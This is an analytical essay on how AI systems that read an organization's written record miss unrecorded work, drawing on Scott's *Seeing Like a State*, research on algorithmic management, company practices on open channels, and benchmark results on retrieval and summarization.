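# What AI oversight of organizations misses when only written work counts

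## Legibility and the problem of managing from a distance

AI oversight of organizations is the use of AI systems to read what people at work write and say on record, and to produce summaries, ratings or instructions that affect those people. Such a system is an *AI overseer*. The *written record* is everything it can read: messages, documents, code, tickets, calendars and transcripts of recorded speech. Long before AI, kings and company directors also had to manage people they never met, using records that left things out.

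Suppose a software company employs two equally valuable engineers, Dana and Ruth. Dana writes everything down. She drafts a design note before she starts, argues in the comments, and keeps her tickets up to date. Ruth goes and talks to people. One Tuesday she overhears that the billing team is about to rebuild something the accounts team finished in March, so she gets two people together for ten minutes and saves six weeks of work. She spends that afternoon helping a new hire whose code keeps failing. In December, an AI overseer reads the year's messages, tickets and code and writes a page on each engineer. Both pages are accurate, but only Dana's is full. Ruth's describes someone who closed a few tickets, because neither the conversation nor the help she gave left a written record.

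The overseer read both pages correctly. A more capable model with the same inputs would have the same trouble, because the pages already differed before the overseer read them. A human manager on the same floor might have noticed what Ruth was doing, or might have noticed only that she was pleasant to be around.

### Scott's argument

The best-known account of this problem is about states. James C. Scott (1936–2024), a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale, published *Seeing Like a State* in 1998 to explain why so many large government schemes to improve people's lives had failed. He begins with the early modern ruler, who knew very little about how many subjects he had, what land they held or what it yielded. Villagers knew these things, but their knowledge was held in local customs, measures and names that made no sense to officials in the capital.

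A ruler in this position depends on go-betweens. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, describes a bargain in which a central government that cannot see what there is to tax cedes autonomy and revenue to local elites who can. When the government's information improves, it can monitor those elites, and replacing them with its own agents becomes more attractive. Middle managers play a similar role in a firm, since they know what the staff are doing and report some of it to their superiors.

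To see for themselves, officials picked out the few features that mattered for taxes, conscription or planning and recorded them in a standard form. Permanent surnames, censuses, land maps and uniform weights came out of this effort. Scott calls the result *legibility*, the degree to which an activity exists in a form that a distant authority can read, compare and act on. Officials can tax and draft a legible population, and they can also vaccinate it and feed it in a famine. Scott says that a state needs legibility for welfare as much as for plunder.

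Then the world begins to change to fit the description. France for a long time taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street and which gave a fair idea of a house's size. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings, and Scott reports that the damage to rural health lasted more than a century. Nobody in the tax office had wanted dark houses. The count had started as a way of describing buildings, and because money depended on it, it became a reason to build them differently. (Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded or punished by it, covers the damage to the measure. Scott's interest is in the damage to the house.)

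Scott argues that every formal order depends on informal practices that its rules do not contain and could not create. His evidence includes the work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow the regulations exactly and work nearly stops. The tactic works only because the rules leave out part of what the job requires.

### The German forests

Scott's opening example is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony in the later eighteenth century. The treasury's accounts treated a forest as yearly timber revenue and left out the grazing, fodder, firewood, fruit, resin, medicine and game it also provided to people nearby.

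Foresters first had to count the trees. In one survey method that Scott describes, assistants walked through the forest in a line with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five tree sizes, and drove the matching nail into every trunk. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftover nails gave the number of trees of each size. Foresters could then use such counts, with tables for a standard tree, to estimate the timber in a whole forest from a desk.

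The second task was to grow forests that fit the tables. Foresters cleared the underbrush and planted trees of a single species, often Norway spruce, all the same age and in straight rows. This worked for a long time. The new forests were easier to inspect, fell and sell, and crews needed less skill to work in them. The first generation of spruce also grew very well.

The first generation of spruce grew well partly because the old mixed forest had built up the soil. The second generation did worse, and Scott cites an estimate that output fell by 20 to 30 percent. Uniform stands were also more vulnerable to storms and pests. Foresters eventually put out nesting boxes and raised ant colonies to replace some of what the underbrush had provided. The harm took about a century to show clearly because a spruce takes most of a century to grow large enough to harvest.

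That delay is the part of the forestry example most relevant to a company trying out an AI overseer. A firm also has reserves built up through earlier, unrecorded work, such as goodwill between teams and juniors whom someone took time to train. A two-quarter trial could show real gains while those reserves ran down. Nobody knows how fast that would happen, and the forestry example doesn't help us estimate it.

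The planted forests are still in trouble. Gabriel Popkin's feature for *Science*, excerpted in Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022), describes a couple near Schwenda who bought a forest of nearly 500 hectares in 2002. Within twenty years, a slope of their neatly arranged spruces was bare. According to the reprint at ArbNet, beetles and drought killed more than 300,000 hectares of German trees between 2018 and the time of the feature, over 2.5 percent of the country's forest. A warming climate drove the drought, so the planting method is only partly to blame.

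Historians have also complicated Scott's account. Jönsson (2024), in *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures*, points out that German foresters were warning about disease and exhausted soil in single-species stands by the 1880s. The paper focuses on Henrik Hesselman, who directed Sweden's Institute of Experimental Forestry and wanted the largest possible timber yields. Hesselman helped set up a national forest inventory, but he held that rational management meant mixed species and methods fitted to each site's soil, and he called pure fir plantations on old beech land "abominations". This is a single case, but it shows that measuring a forest does not require simplifying it. Scott himself treats simplification as only one of four conditions that must combine to cause outright disaster.

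### What the record leaves out

The planners lacked practical local skill, which is gained by experience and hard to state as rules. Scott called this skill *métis*, a Greek word. In one of his examples, a captain crosses an ocean using general principles of navigation, then hands the ship over to a harbour pilot who knows that port's currents, sandbars and traffic.

Two related terms come from other fields. *Tacit knowledge* is what people know how to do but have not stated, or cannot fully state. Métis is largely tacit, but tacit knowledge also includes skills that don't depend on local conditions, such as riding a bicycle. *Invisible work* is work that an organization depends on but does not record or credit. It need not involve special skill. Taking notes and calming an angry customer both count, and a person could describe either if asked. Ruth's year contains both kinds of omission.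 She could have written up the corridor conversation but didn't, and she would have found it much harder to explain in writing how she knew it was worth interrupting two people.

Scott's officials simplified because no inspector had time to take in a whole province. A language model can read every message in a company, so nobody has to sort the staff into a few categories first. Scott's argument therefore applies less strongly to AI than to spreadsheets. But it still applies to what the model can read and what it reports. Ruth's conversation never becomes text, so the model misses it, and the executive who employs four thousand people still wants a page or a number for each of them.

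### From states to software companies

Sean Goedecke's *Seeing like a software company* applies Scott's idea to the kind of firm where Dana and Ruth would work. Goedecke defines legible work as work that has an estimate and a paper trail and does not depend on particular people being available. Such work gives managers control, and Goedecke notes that his list of what they can do with it does not include making good software. A department head in a legible company knows every current project and every project that shipped last quarter, can plan at least a quarter ahead, and can assign the whole department to an emergency.

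Legible processes are slow. An engineer who needs a one-line change from another team is supposed to file a request, which goes through planning and estimation and may not emerge for weeks or months. In practice, the engineer messages a friend on that team, who makes the change at once and may or may not create a ticket. Goedecke thinks companies depend on these backchannels at every level. Even a question asked formally in a meeting has often been rehearsed in private. Managers know this and sometimes authorize people to work outside the process. When the database is about to fail, for example, they choose a few trusted engineers, give them a loose mandate and suspend the process.

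Goedecke argues that large firms put up with the delay because big corporate customers pay extremely well and want commitments a year or two ahead, which only a legible company can make. He admits that this goes beyond his expertise, and some of his readers preferred other explanations, such as internal control or the difficulty of communicating at scale. The essay is an experienced engineer's account of his trade and contains no measurements. He also misstates Scott's account of the forests, writing that they yielded less wood from the start. In Scott's account, they yielded more at first and less later.

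Its most useful observation for AI oversight comes in a late addition, where Goedecke half agrees with another engineer's objection that most legibility in companies is an illusion that makes managers feel better. When executives impose written quarterly goals, he writes, people make things up at first. But promotions come to depend on the goals, and after a few years everyone is really working toward them. The French window tax worked in the same way. An AI overseer's page on Ruth may describe her poorly this year, but fairly well after three years of pay decisions have led her to stay at her desk and type.

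### What algorithmic management does to workers

Companies have for some time used software to direct, monitor, evaluate, reward or dismiss workers, a practice called *algorithmic management*. Figures for how common it is depend heavily on the definition. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, in which 90 percent of those in the United States said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40 percent in Japan. These tools need not involve AI, and a program that allocates shifts counts. Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, gives a much lower figure for the narrower category of workplaces where algorithms or AI make decisions that affect employees' working lives. The figure closest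 to the case of Dana and Ruth also comes from the OECD survey. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, cites the survey's finding that 55 percent of US firms monitor workers' conversations.

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) is the standard reference on the effects on workers. It reviews research from several disciplines and sorts it by what employers do with the software.

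Organizations use algorithms to direct people by recommending some actions and restricting others. Sometimes this clearly works better than human judgement. A crisis text service found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict that a texter needed emergency help. It moved such messages up the queue, and the wait for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39. The approach went badly at a telecommunications company, where salespeople received recommendations about which customers to approach but couldn't see the reasons. They depended on commission and often disagreed with the recommendations, so they only pretended to comply, and the company eventually fired many of them.

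Employers also use software to evaluate workers by recording and rating their performance. In one warehouse, a handheld scanner lowered a worker's score for being late or for searching a bin that did not hold the right item. A consistently low score sent an alert to a manager. Another firm combined the opinions of managers, peers and clients into a single "kharma" number, and contractors with higher numbers got better access to new projects. Finally, employers use software to discipline workers by rewarding some and replacing others. Uber could immediately deactivate drivers for low passenger ratings or for turning down too many trips, and the freelance marketplace Upwork closed the accounts of people who kept submitting proposals without winning work.

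Kellogg and colleagues associate these practices with frustration, stress, loss of privacy, insecure work and discrimination. They often return to how hard it is for workers to object. Workers may not know what data the employer holds, so they cannot correct it, and the manager they might once have argued with is no longer there.

It is unclear how far these findings carry over to an office with an AI overseer. Many of the review's cases come from ride-hailing, online piecework and warehouses, where software could already capture much of the job. The review appeared before language models could summarize a year of somebody's correspondence, though it mentions tools that scanned email and chat for mood, productivity and signs that a person might quit. The three also chose a theory that expects conflict between employers and workers, to counterbalance research that had looked mainly at efficiency.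 In discussing bias, they concede that the studies lacked comparisons with the older processes, so nobody could say when the new ones were worse. The review is good evidence that these harms occur, but it cannot settle whether a worker would have been better off under a foreman.

### The case for legibility

Much of the local knowledge that a group's members value can look to outsiders like a way of excluding them. Scott himself recounts that before uniform measures, a lord could lend grain in one bushel and collect his rents in a larger one, so peasants had good reason to want a single standard. Goedecke, who is fond of backchannels, says that they work far better for a well-liked engineer than for a new one, and that some people use them to get free work out of naive colleagues.

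Records can also counter prejudice. One study in the review by Kellogg and colleagues found that clients on online work platforms at first discriminated against workers from poorer countries. Once the platforms supplied data on the quality of each person's work, those workers could overcome the stereotype. Another study found that employers who settled disputes through personal relationships could follow due process less closely than employers who used algorithmic systems.

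Legibility also makes scale possible. *No taxation without informational foundation*, by vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, combines cross-national statistics with the histories of Argentina and Chile and concludes that a state's capacity to gather information helps it build the capacity to tax. No large public service lasts long without taxation. In *Ambiguity, legibility, and working in the open*, Belshaw observes that open-source contributors, who often share no office or boss, manage with little formal hierarchy because everyone can see the discussion, the issues and the code. A newcomer can look up why somebody made a decision five years ago. At Dana's company, a newcomer can do the same with Dana's notes but not with what Ruth did in the corridor.

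In the OECD's survey, 60 percent of managers who use these tools said the software improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information and letting them decide faster. They were judging their own decisions. Nearly two-thirds of the same group had at least one worry, most often that nobody was clearly accountable when the software got something wrong.

The example assumes that Ruth is worth as much as Dana, but a real company would have to establish that. If it relies on her manager's word, the manager's friends will get credit for unrecorded work as well as Ruth. A written record that understates Ruth's contribution may still treat the rest of the staff more fairly than a manager's memory would.

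How much staff share in this benefit depends on who can read the record. Belshaw distinguishes openness that helps people coordinate from openness that serves mainly to control them, and notes that open-source contributors still choose what to show others. The workers in the review by Kellogg and colleagues often could neither choose what was shown nor see the record themselves. One large marketplace for skilled freelancers replaced its public star ratings with a score calculated by a secret method, partly to stop people from gaming it. Clients still used the score to choose freelancers, who could no longer tell what had raised or lowered it.

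## How work gets into the written record, and whose work does not

An AI overseer can take account of Ruth's work only if the work produces text (*capture*) and the company lets the overseer read that text (*access*). The overseer then writes a summary, which leaves out more of the work.

The share of a person's relevant work that reaches the final summary is that person's *coverage*. As a rough formula:

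coverage = share of the work that leaves text × share of that text the overseer can open × share of what it opens that survives into the summary

Suppose Ruth's work leaves text for 16 hours of a 40-hour week, and a quarter of that text is in private messages. The overseer can read 12 hours' worth, so it can cover at most 30 percent of her week, even if the summary drops nothing. Dana leaves text for 32 hours and keeps nine-tenths of it in the open, so her maximum is 72 percent. These figures are invented, and hours are a poor unit, since ten minutes in a corridor saved six weeks. But they show how ordinary differences in habit multiply. Other people can also raise Ruth's maximum by writing about her work. If the new hire writes on a ticket that Ruth found the bug, some of Ruth's afternoon gets into the record.

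### Work that leaves no text

Software engineers' work is unusually easy to record because their product is text. The record of a code change includes a name, a time and the exact lines that changed. A hospital porter, an electrician or a cook leaves very few written records, and those mostly show that a job is finished.

Employers do collect data on physical work. The monitoring tools listed in the OECD's employer survey include software that tracks workers' location, speed, fatigue and safety. A location tracker can show that a maintenance technician stood beside a pump for nine minutes, but not that she heard a bearing failing and replaced it in time. Because the pump didn't break down, there is no breakdown ticket either.

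Speech is recorded in some jobs but not in others. Call centres routinely record their calls, and video meetings now produce a transcript if someone switches the feature on. When a sales representative rings a client from the car, the only record is the phone number and the length of the call. The same is true of the two minutes when people stay on the line after a recording stops to say what they thought of the plan.

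The correct result of some work is that nothing happens. An engineer who spends an hour reviewing a colleague's proposal and rightly concludes that it needs no comment leaves the same written record as one who never opened it.

The written record is also growing through employers' AI tools, which staff may not think of as a source of records. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) warns that everything they type into these tools is a record. Microsoft's compliance software audits every exchange with its Copilot assistant and copies the prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. If a new hire asks Copilot why her code keeps failing, she leaves a full transcript, but if she asks Ruth instead, she leaves no record. An overseer comparing the two sources of help would therefore find much more evidence of Copilot's help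 than of Ruth's.

### Text that the overseer may not open

A lot of work leaves text that an AI system has no permission to read. Private messages are the largest everyday example. Restricted files are another, and some jobs produce far more of them than others. Someone who investigates harassment complaints, negotiates an acquisition or handles security breaches may write all day and have good reason to restrict almost all of it. An AI overseer that rated the whole company from its open channels would have almost no record of that person's work.

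Some text is kept where the company can't access it, such as in a client's ticketing system, a group chat on personal phones, or a paper notebook. Other text is restricted for reasons no one remembers. For example, someone may have made a channel private for a sensitive week, and the project stayed there.

Companies can repair a loss of access far more easily than a loss of capture, because changing a setting can open a year of old messages but can't recover a conversation that nobody recorded. Access failures are also easier to report, since software can count the files it could not open and print that number on each employee's page. It can't count unrecorded conversations, although a calendar entry with no notes attached is a hint that one took place. Stating on Ruth's page that a quarter of her messages were closed to the overseer would help readers a great deal, but she would still look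 idle for the 24 hours that left no text.

People often choose a private message because they are uncomfortable being seen working something out, not because they want secrecy. In *Turning conversation into knowledge*, an interview with Anthropic, Jaime DeLanghe, chief product officer at the workplace chat service Slack, says this discomfort is the main reason once a company has restricted access to its sensitive material. People don't want the whole company to see a half-formed question. The interview recommends that colleagues respond to such questions in good faith, which is sensible but hard to guarantee. Whether people keep asking once the channel is open depends on how they react to being recorded.

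### How companies widen the record

*Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, states the new policy most plainly. The June article, by Kristen Swanson, advises firms that put AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as searching files or writing code) into the same chat channels as their staff. Swanson writes that for an agent, "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist." She explains that agents get their understanding entirely from the chat, code, documents and meeting notes that a team makes searchable, and learn nothing from private messages, hallway conversations or restricted documents.

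Anthropic's teams make new channels public within the company by default and record every decision in a channel, a document or notes. They write the notes so that agents can find them. Anthropic's *Getting started checklist*, for teams trying this for the first time, adds the daily task of posting any decisions people made that day in meetings or private messages.

The company draws a few security boundaries around whole Slack workspaces, transcript collections and document libraries, and every person and agent inside a boundary can read everything in it. Swanson's reason is that deciding item by item wears people out and leaves them unsure what they may share. Employees can still message Claude privately about sensitive matters, but inside the boundary they make fewer decisions about who reads what, so they also have fewer chances to refuse access.

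Swanson reports three benefits. Agents that can read a team's decisions don't propose projects the team has already dropped, agents with other teams' specifications can recommend designs that worked elsewhere, and agents find relevant work that people would have missed, because they read so much faster. She gives no figures, and the article promotes a product, but her last claim is still easy to believe, and it applies to Ruth's Tuesday. If the billing and accounts teams had both put their plans in open channels, an agent reading both could have found the duplicated rebuild, even if Ruth had been on holiday.

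DeLanghe supports the idea that a record's value depends on its reader. She recalls research from Slack's early days showing that conversation did not turn into knowledge. It piled up, and people kept repeating themselves. She thinks people didn't have time to make sense of it all, but agents do. She runs product for a company that has recommended open channels since it started, so she isn't neutral, but the admission about the early research goes against her employer's interest.

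Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), describes a company where, by August, the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour a person worked. In a passage that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, the study calls private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace." The June article gives advice, but the word "discouraged" in this October study describes a norm that employees already feel. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) similarly describes staff under increasing pressure to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information.

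Text that is open and searchable can still be wrong. If a page still names Ruth as the owner of a tool she gave up last year, agents that read it may keep sending her questions about it. A company that treats its documents as the main source of truth has to pay somebody to keep them accurate, and that work also earns little credit.

One trend in the study is the growth of machine-written text. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports the study's estimates of how long people would need to read what their agents produce in a week. The estimates are 12 hours for marketing and communications staff, 26 for legal and policy staff, 43 for finance staff, and 424 for engineers and researchers, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. At the study's assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours is more than six million words.

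The median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who attributes part of the rise to growth and hiring in non-technical roles. Among technical staff who don't manage anyone, the rise is still 16 percent. Hochstein reports that the researchers guess engineers now spend more time on strategy, which takes conversation to settle. If they are right, the written record of an engineer's week is filling up with text the engineer neither wrote nor could have read, while more of the engineer's judgement is going into speech. Transcripts would capture some of that speech, but an overseer would still have to work out which of the six million words are evidence about the engineer.

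The study shows how strongly research relies on work that leaves text. Its main measures of output are code produced, sales closed and contracts processed. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), describes the main comparison, between 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who had not yet done so, adjusted for fixed differences between individuals and between months. The adopters' code submissions rose quickly. To check quality, the researchers measured how much code was deleted or reversed within 90 days, and found no significant difference between agent-written and handwritten code. The comparison is careful, but it cannot show whether an engineer who makes five times as many submissions helps colleagues more or less than before. Besides using usage logs, messages and calendars, the team interviewed 17 employees.

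Shopify, which runs software for online shops, has gone further than Anthropic by having its agent, River, decline requests sent in private messages. River works in the company's Slack, where it can read and write code, run tests and query data. When someone messages it privately, it politely suggests opening a public channel instead. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive, explained the rule to staff in May 2026 in a post titled *Learning on the Shop floor*.

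Lütke's main reason is apprenticeship. At 16 he left school to work at a Siemens subsidiary, and learned to program by making coffee for good programmers and staying around them until he picked up their judgement. He argues that when people use an AI tool in a private window, only the person at the keyboard learns anything. With River, a support engineer can watch a backend engineer get the right log query from the agent and do the same the next day. New hires scroll back to see how senior people frame a request. More than a hundred people follow Lütke's own channel, where they add context, help with reviews and remind him that his skills are rusty.

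In the 30 days before the post, 5,938 employees worked with River in 4,450 channels. In the last week of that period, River wrote about one in eight of the code changes that Shopify accepted into its main codebase. Lütke also reports that River's merge rate, the share of its proposed changes that staff accept, rose from 36 to 77 percent in two months without a change of model. He credits the rise to employees who saw where River got stuck and wrote down the information it needed.

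That is the best figure any of these companies gives for the value of writing things down, but it is a before-and-after figure with no comparison group. Over the same two months, people presumably also learned which tasks to give River, which would raise the rate by itself. Some of the improvement probably comes from the written instructions, since twelve teams reusing one person's notes on the data warehouse could plausibly get better results. An agent that worked in private but shared the same notes might have improved nearly as much, but Shopify didn't try that.

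River's rule makes public only what employees say to River. They can still message each other privately, and Ruth can still walk over to someone's desk. Lütke would prefer little private messaging, because he thinks it is quick for the people involved and slow for everyone else. Goedecke's backchannels are a fair example of both effects.

### Sharing context and rating people

Neither Anthropic's guidance nor Lütke's post describes using the record to rate employees. In both, agents read so that work goes faster and people stop duplicating it. (Anthropic's staff do carry out performance reviews, Hochstein notes, but the ones in the study are of agents.)

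The same gap in the record has different consequences depending on what the AI is used for. If a context-sharing agent misses Ruth's corridor conversation, it may suggest a project that two teams have already ruled out, and somebody will correct it. If a rating system misses the conversation, Ruth gets a smaller raise, and she may never learn why. People tend to notice the first kind of error in the course of the work, but the second kind can go unnoticed for years.

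However, only company policy and sometimes law keep the two uses apart. A manager can use a searchable archive built for coordination to appraise work simply by typing a different question. DeLanghe is wary of judging anything by activity on Slack, since a rise in messages can mean that people can't find what they need or weren't clear the first time. She says that linking use of these tools to business results still takes "a lot of leaps of faith."

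The best figures on how often firms use software to rate people come from the OECD's employer survey, which Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) report in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. The survey covers 15 uses of software in three groups. The evaluation group includes setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard.

| Managers whose firms use software for | Instructing workers | Monitoring workers | Evaluating workers |
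|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 25% | 32% | 11% |

European firms are about half as likely to evaluate workers with software as to monitor them with it, while American firms commonly do both. A separate OECD summary, *AI and work*, reports that 76 percent of American managers say their firms use ten or more of the 15 tools, while most European firms use between three and five. Across all six countries, 23 percent of managers say their firm uses software to reward good work, and 14 percent say it does so to sanction bad work.

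These numbers are too high to serve as an estimate of AI oversight because, as the OECD acknowledges, its definition includes software that collects data about workers without processing it. Even the item on the content or tone of conversations, calls and emails, the source of TUAC's 55 percent for American firms, doesn't distinguish a language model reading a year of messages from a program flagging swear words on a support line. The answers also come from managers, who may not know everything their personnel department has bought.

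In a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, 33 percent had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, published in October 2026. Another 27 percent had used it to prepare for an uncomfortable conversation, and 31 percent to resolve a conflict in the team. A similar survey a year earlier found that 41 percent had drafted or revised a review with AI. The two surveys worded the question differently, so the drop may not reflect a change in use.

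A manager who asks a chatbot to polish an appraisal has not handed the judgement to an AI overseer. The chatbot works from whatever the manager pastes in, which might be six bullet points from memory, so Ruth's chances depend on whether her manager remembers what happened in the corridor. Software that helps to evaluate workers is normal in the United States and a minority practice in Europe, and perhaps a third of managers have had AI help with a review. Neither survey measures how many firms let a model read the whole record and rate people from it. Employers may also discipline staff over what is in the record less often than staff fear. As of late September 2026, Illingworth knew of no proven case of an employer punishing someone for what they typed into a company AI tool.

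### The cost of writing things down

One answer to Ruth's problem is for her to write more. If she has three useful conversations a day and spends ten minutes writing up each, the notes will take two and a half hours a week, or about 6 percent of her time. Whether they are worth writing depends on who reads them, but she would spend the time either way.

Doctors must document what they do for the next doctor, the insurer and a possible lawsuit, and this takes up much of their day. In *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky and colleagues, 2016), observers followed 57 American doctors for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27 percent of the office day face to face with patients and 49 percent on electronic records and desk work. Those who kept diaries reported another hour or two of work at night. *Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt and colleagues, 2017) used software logs from 142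 family doctors in Wisconsin and found that they spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour workday in the records system.

Some of that time goes to orders, test results and messages, which records systems also handle. The time spent writing isn't wasted, since a complete note can stop a clinician who doesn't know the patient from prescribing a drug that the patient reacts to. But even though the record has obvious uses in their profession, they still spent more of their office day on it than with their patients.

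AI scribes are meant to keep the written record while reducing the time doctors spend on it. The software transcribes the consultation and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual practice. Doctors given a scribe called Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5 percent compared with the control group. For Microsoft's scribe, the difference was 1.7 percent and could easily have been chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which lowers the average time saved. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial with 66 participants at UW Health in Wisconsin, which found lower burnout scores and roughly half an hour less documentation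 a day.

So automatic capture saves some of the work of keeping a record, but far from all of it, partly because someone still has to check the draft. The UCLA doctors said the notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors, including omissions. A scribe that works from sound also misses whatever nobody says. When a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen and finds it soft, the finding reaches the note only if the doctor says it aloud or types it in afterwards. An office transcript has the same limitation. If Ruth held her conversations in a room with a microphone, it would spare her the typing, but it would still miss the glance at a colleague's screen that made her realize something was wrong.

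## How a language model turns the record into a judgement

Four steps turn the text an overseer is allowed to open into a page about Ruth. Software searches for passages that bear on the question (*retrieval*), and a language model condenses them (*summary*). The model also has to work out who did what (*attribution*) and compare the result with the company's criteria (*rating*). One model often does all of this in a single run, so when a page is wrong, a manager can't easily tell which step failed. Dunham (2026) reports in *The one thing AI feedback tools can't account for* that a growing number of platforms already draft review summaries from Slack, project trackers and goal-setting systems.

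### How the losses multiply

Suppose Omar and Lena do equally valuable work. Seventy percent of Omar's work leaves text. The overseer may open 80 percent of that text, its search finds 60 percent of what it may open, and the summary keeps 70 percent of what the search finds. Omar's coverage is then:

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 0.24

Lena does more of her work by talking, so only 30 percent of it leaves text. If the other rates are the same, her coverage is:

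0.30 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 0.10

A reader who took the two pages at face value would think Omar had done 2.3 times as much as Lena. The last three rates cancel out of that comparison, so a better search tool or a better model would raise both figures but leave the ratio at 70 to 30.

These figures are invented, and the multiplication assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that a piece of work's chance of passing one stage doesn't depend on whether it passes the others. It also assumes that the later stages treat Omar and Lena alike. Neither is likely to be quite true, and the result changes a good deal when they fail:

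| Assumption | Omar | Lena | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stages, same later rates for both | 24% | 10% | 2.3 |
| The same pieces of work pass every stage | 60% | 30% | 2.0 |
| Lena writes tersely, so the search finds 40% of her text and the summary keeps 50% of that | 24% | 5% | 4.9 |
| Everyone gets a full page, so the summary keeps all that the search finds on Lena | 24% | 14% | 1.6 |

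In the second row, coverage equals the rate at the weakest stage. A design document might fit that pattern, since it is easy to open, find and summarize. Work that does well at one stage can also do badly at another. If people write most carefully about security breaches, but do so in channels closed to the overseer, coverage of that work could be close to zero even though each stage's rate is fairly high on average.

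### Retrieval

Retrieval takes a question and an archive and returns a small set of passages. It is necessary because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a large company writes far more than that in a year. Passages the search misses don't affect what the model writes, however good the model is.

The closest test of this on current systems is *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026). The team built a mock research lab with 15 Slack channels, about 3,000 messages, 14 code repositories and nine Google Docs. People and AI agents carried out real research projects in it, and people wrote or substantially rewrote about 70 percent of the messages. The team put 140 questions to 33 combinations of models and agent software. Three researchers who had not helped build the test answered the same questions and could use AI tools.

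| Percent correct | Finding information | Spotting unanswerable questions | Summarizing | Inferring how people behave | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 91 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 71 | 90 | 77 | 83 | 80 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 81 | 63 | 71 | 80 | 74 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68 | 72 | 72 | 83 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62 | 54 | 66 | 60 | 60 |

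The best system's overall score was within the margin of error of the human average, but most systems scored below 66 percent. The clearest gap was in finding information, where no system came within nine points of the human testers. The archive also held only 3,000 messages, which a company where 4,000 people each send 20 messages a day would produce in under twenty minutes.

Agents often stopped searching too early. When asked for the last meeting between two collaborators, an agent may find one, check the messages around it and answer, although another channel shows that they met again later. In one run, an agent saw the message "reading the EM paper rn" from a researcher called Marcus three times in 93 steps. It never worked out that EM stood for emergent misalignment, and eventually named a different paper that people had mentioned by its full title. Someone on the project would probably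 have understood the abbreviation at once, but an agent that misses such shorthand favours people who spell everything out.

Some agents searched for the words in the question and, when they didn't find them, concluded that there was nothing to report. When asked who on the team had been reluctant to take on work, one agent found no message that used those words and named no one, though one person kept declining tasks, going silent for days and missing deadlines. This kind of search also misses helpful work, because people don't usually announce that they are coordinating two teams before they do it.

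How much an overseer misses also depends on how much its owner will spend. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 49 percent at a low effort setting and 68 percent at a high one. Giving agents the messages as files, so they could read whole conversations instead of relying on a search tool, raised scores by an average of about eight points. Claude Opus 5.5, the newest model in that comparison, gained only one point.

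### Summary

The summary step condenses the retrieved passages into a page, so it has to leave things out. It goes wrong when it drops a detail that limited a claim, which makes the claim stronger than the passages support.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned findings about particular patients into statements about patients in general, past-tense results into present-tense ones, or descriptions into recommendations. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Experts had also summarized some of the same articles for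 doctors, and the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

A language model writing a staff review might shorten "Ruth missed two deadlines in May while covering for a colleague" to "Ruth misses deadlines." The short version turns two events into a trait, and a manager who reads only the review can't tell that anything is missing.

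Summaries by the three Claude models, however, did not differ significantly from the originals, and the request for accuracy helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All ten models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but current agents still make this kind of error. When Li and colleagues asked for a summary of Marcus's research to support a recommendation letter, an agent found the right projects but wrote that he appeared to have "led or substantially driven" a study. He had mainly run a benchmark that other people built. The agent probably overstated his role because the summary was for a recommendation letter. A manager who asks for evidence of poor performance might get an exaggeration in the other direction.

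### Attribution

To attribute work, a language model reads passages with names on them and produces statements about who did what. The record shows who typed something, but that person may not have done the work. An attribution error moves coverage from one person to another.

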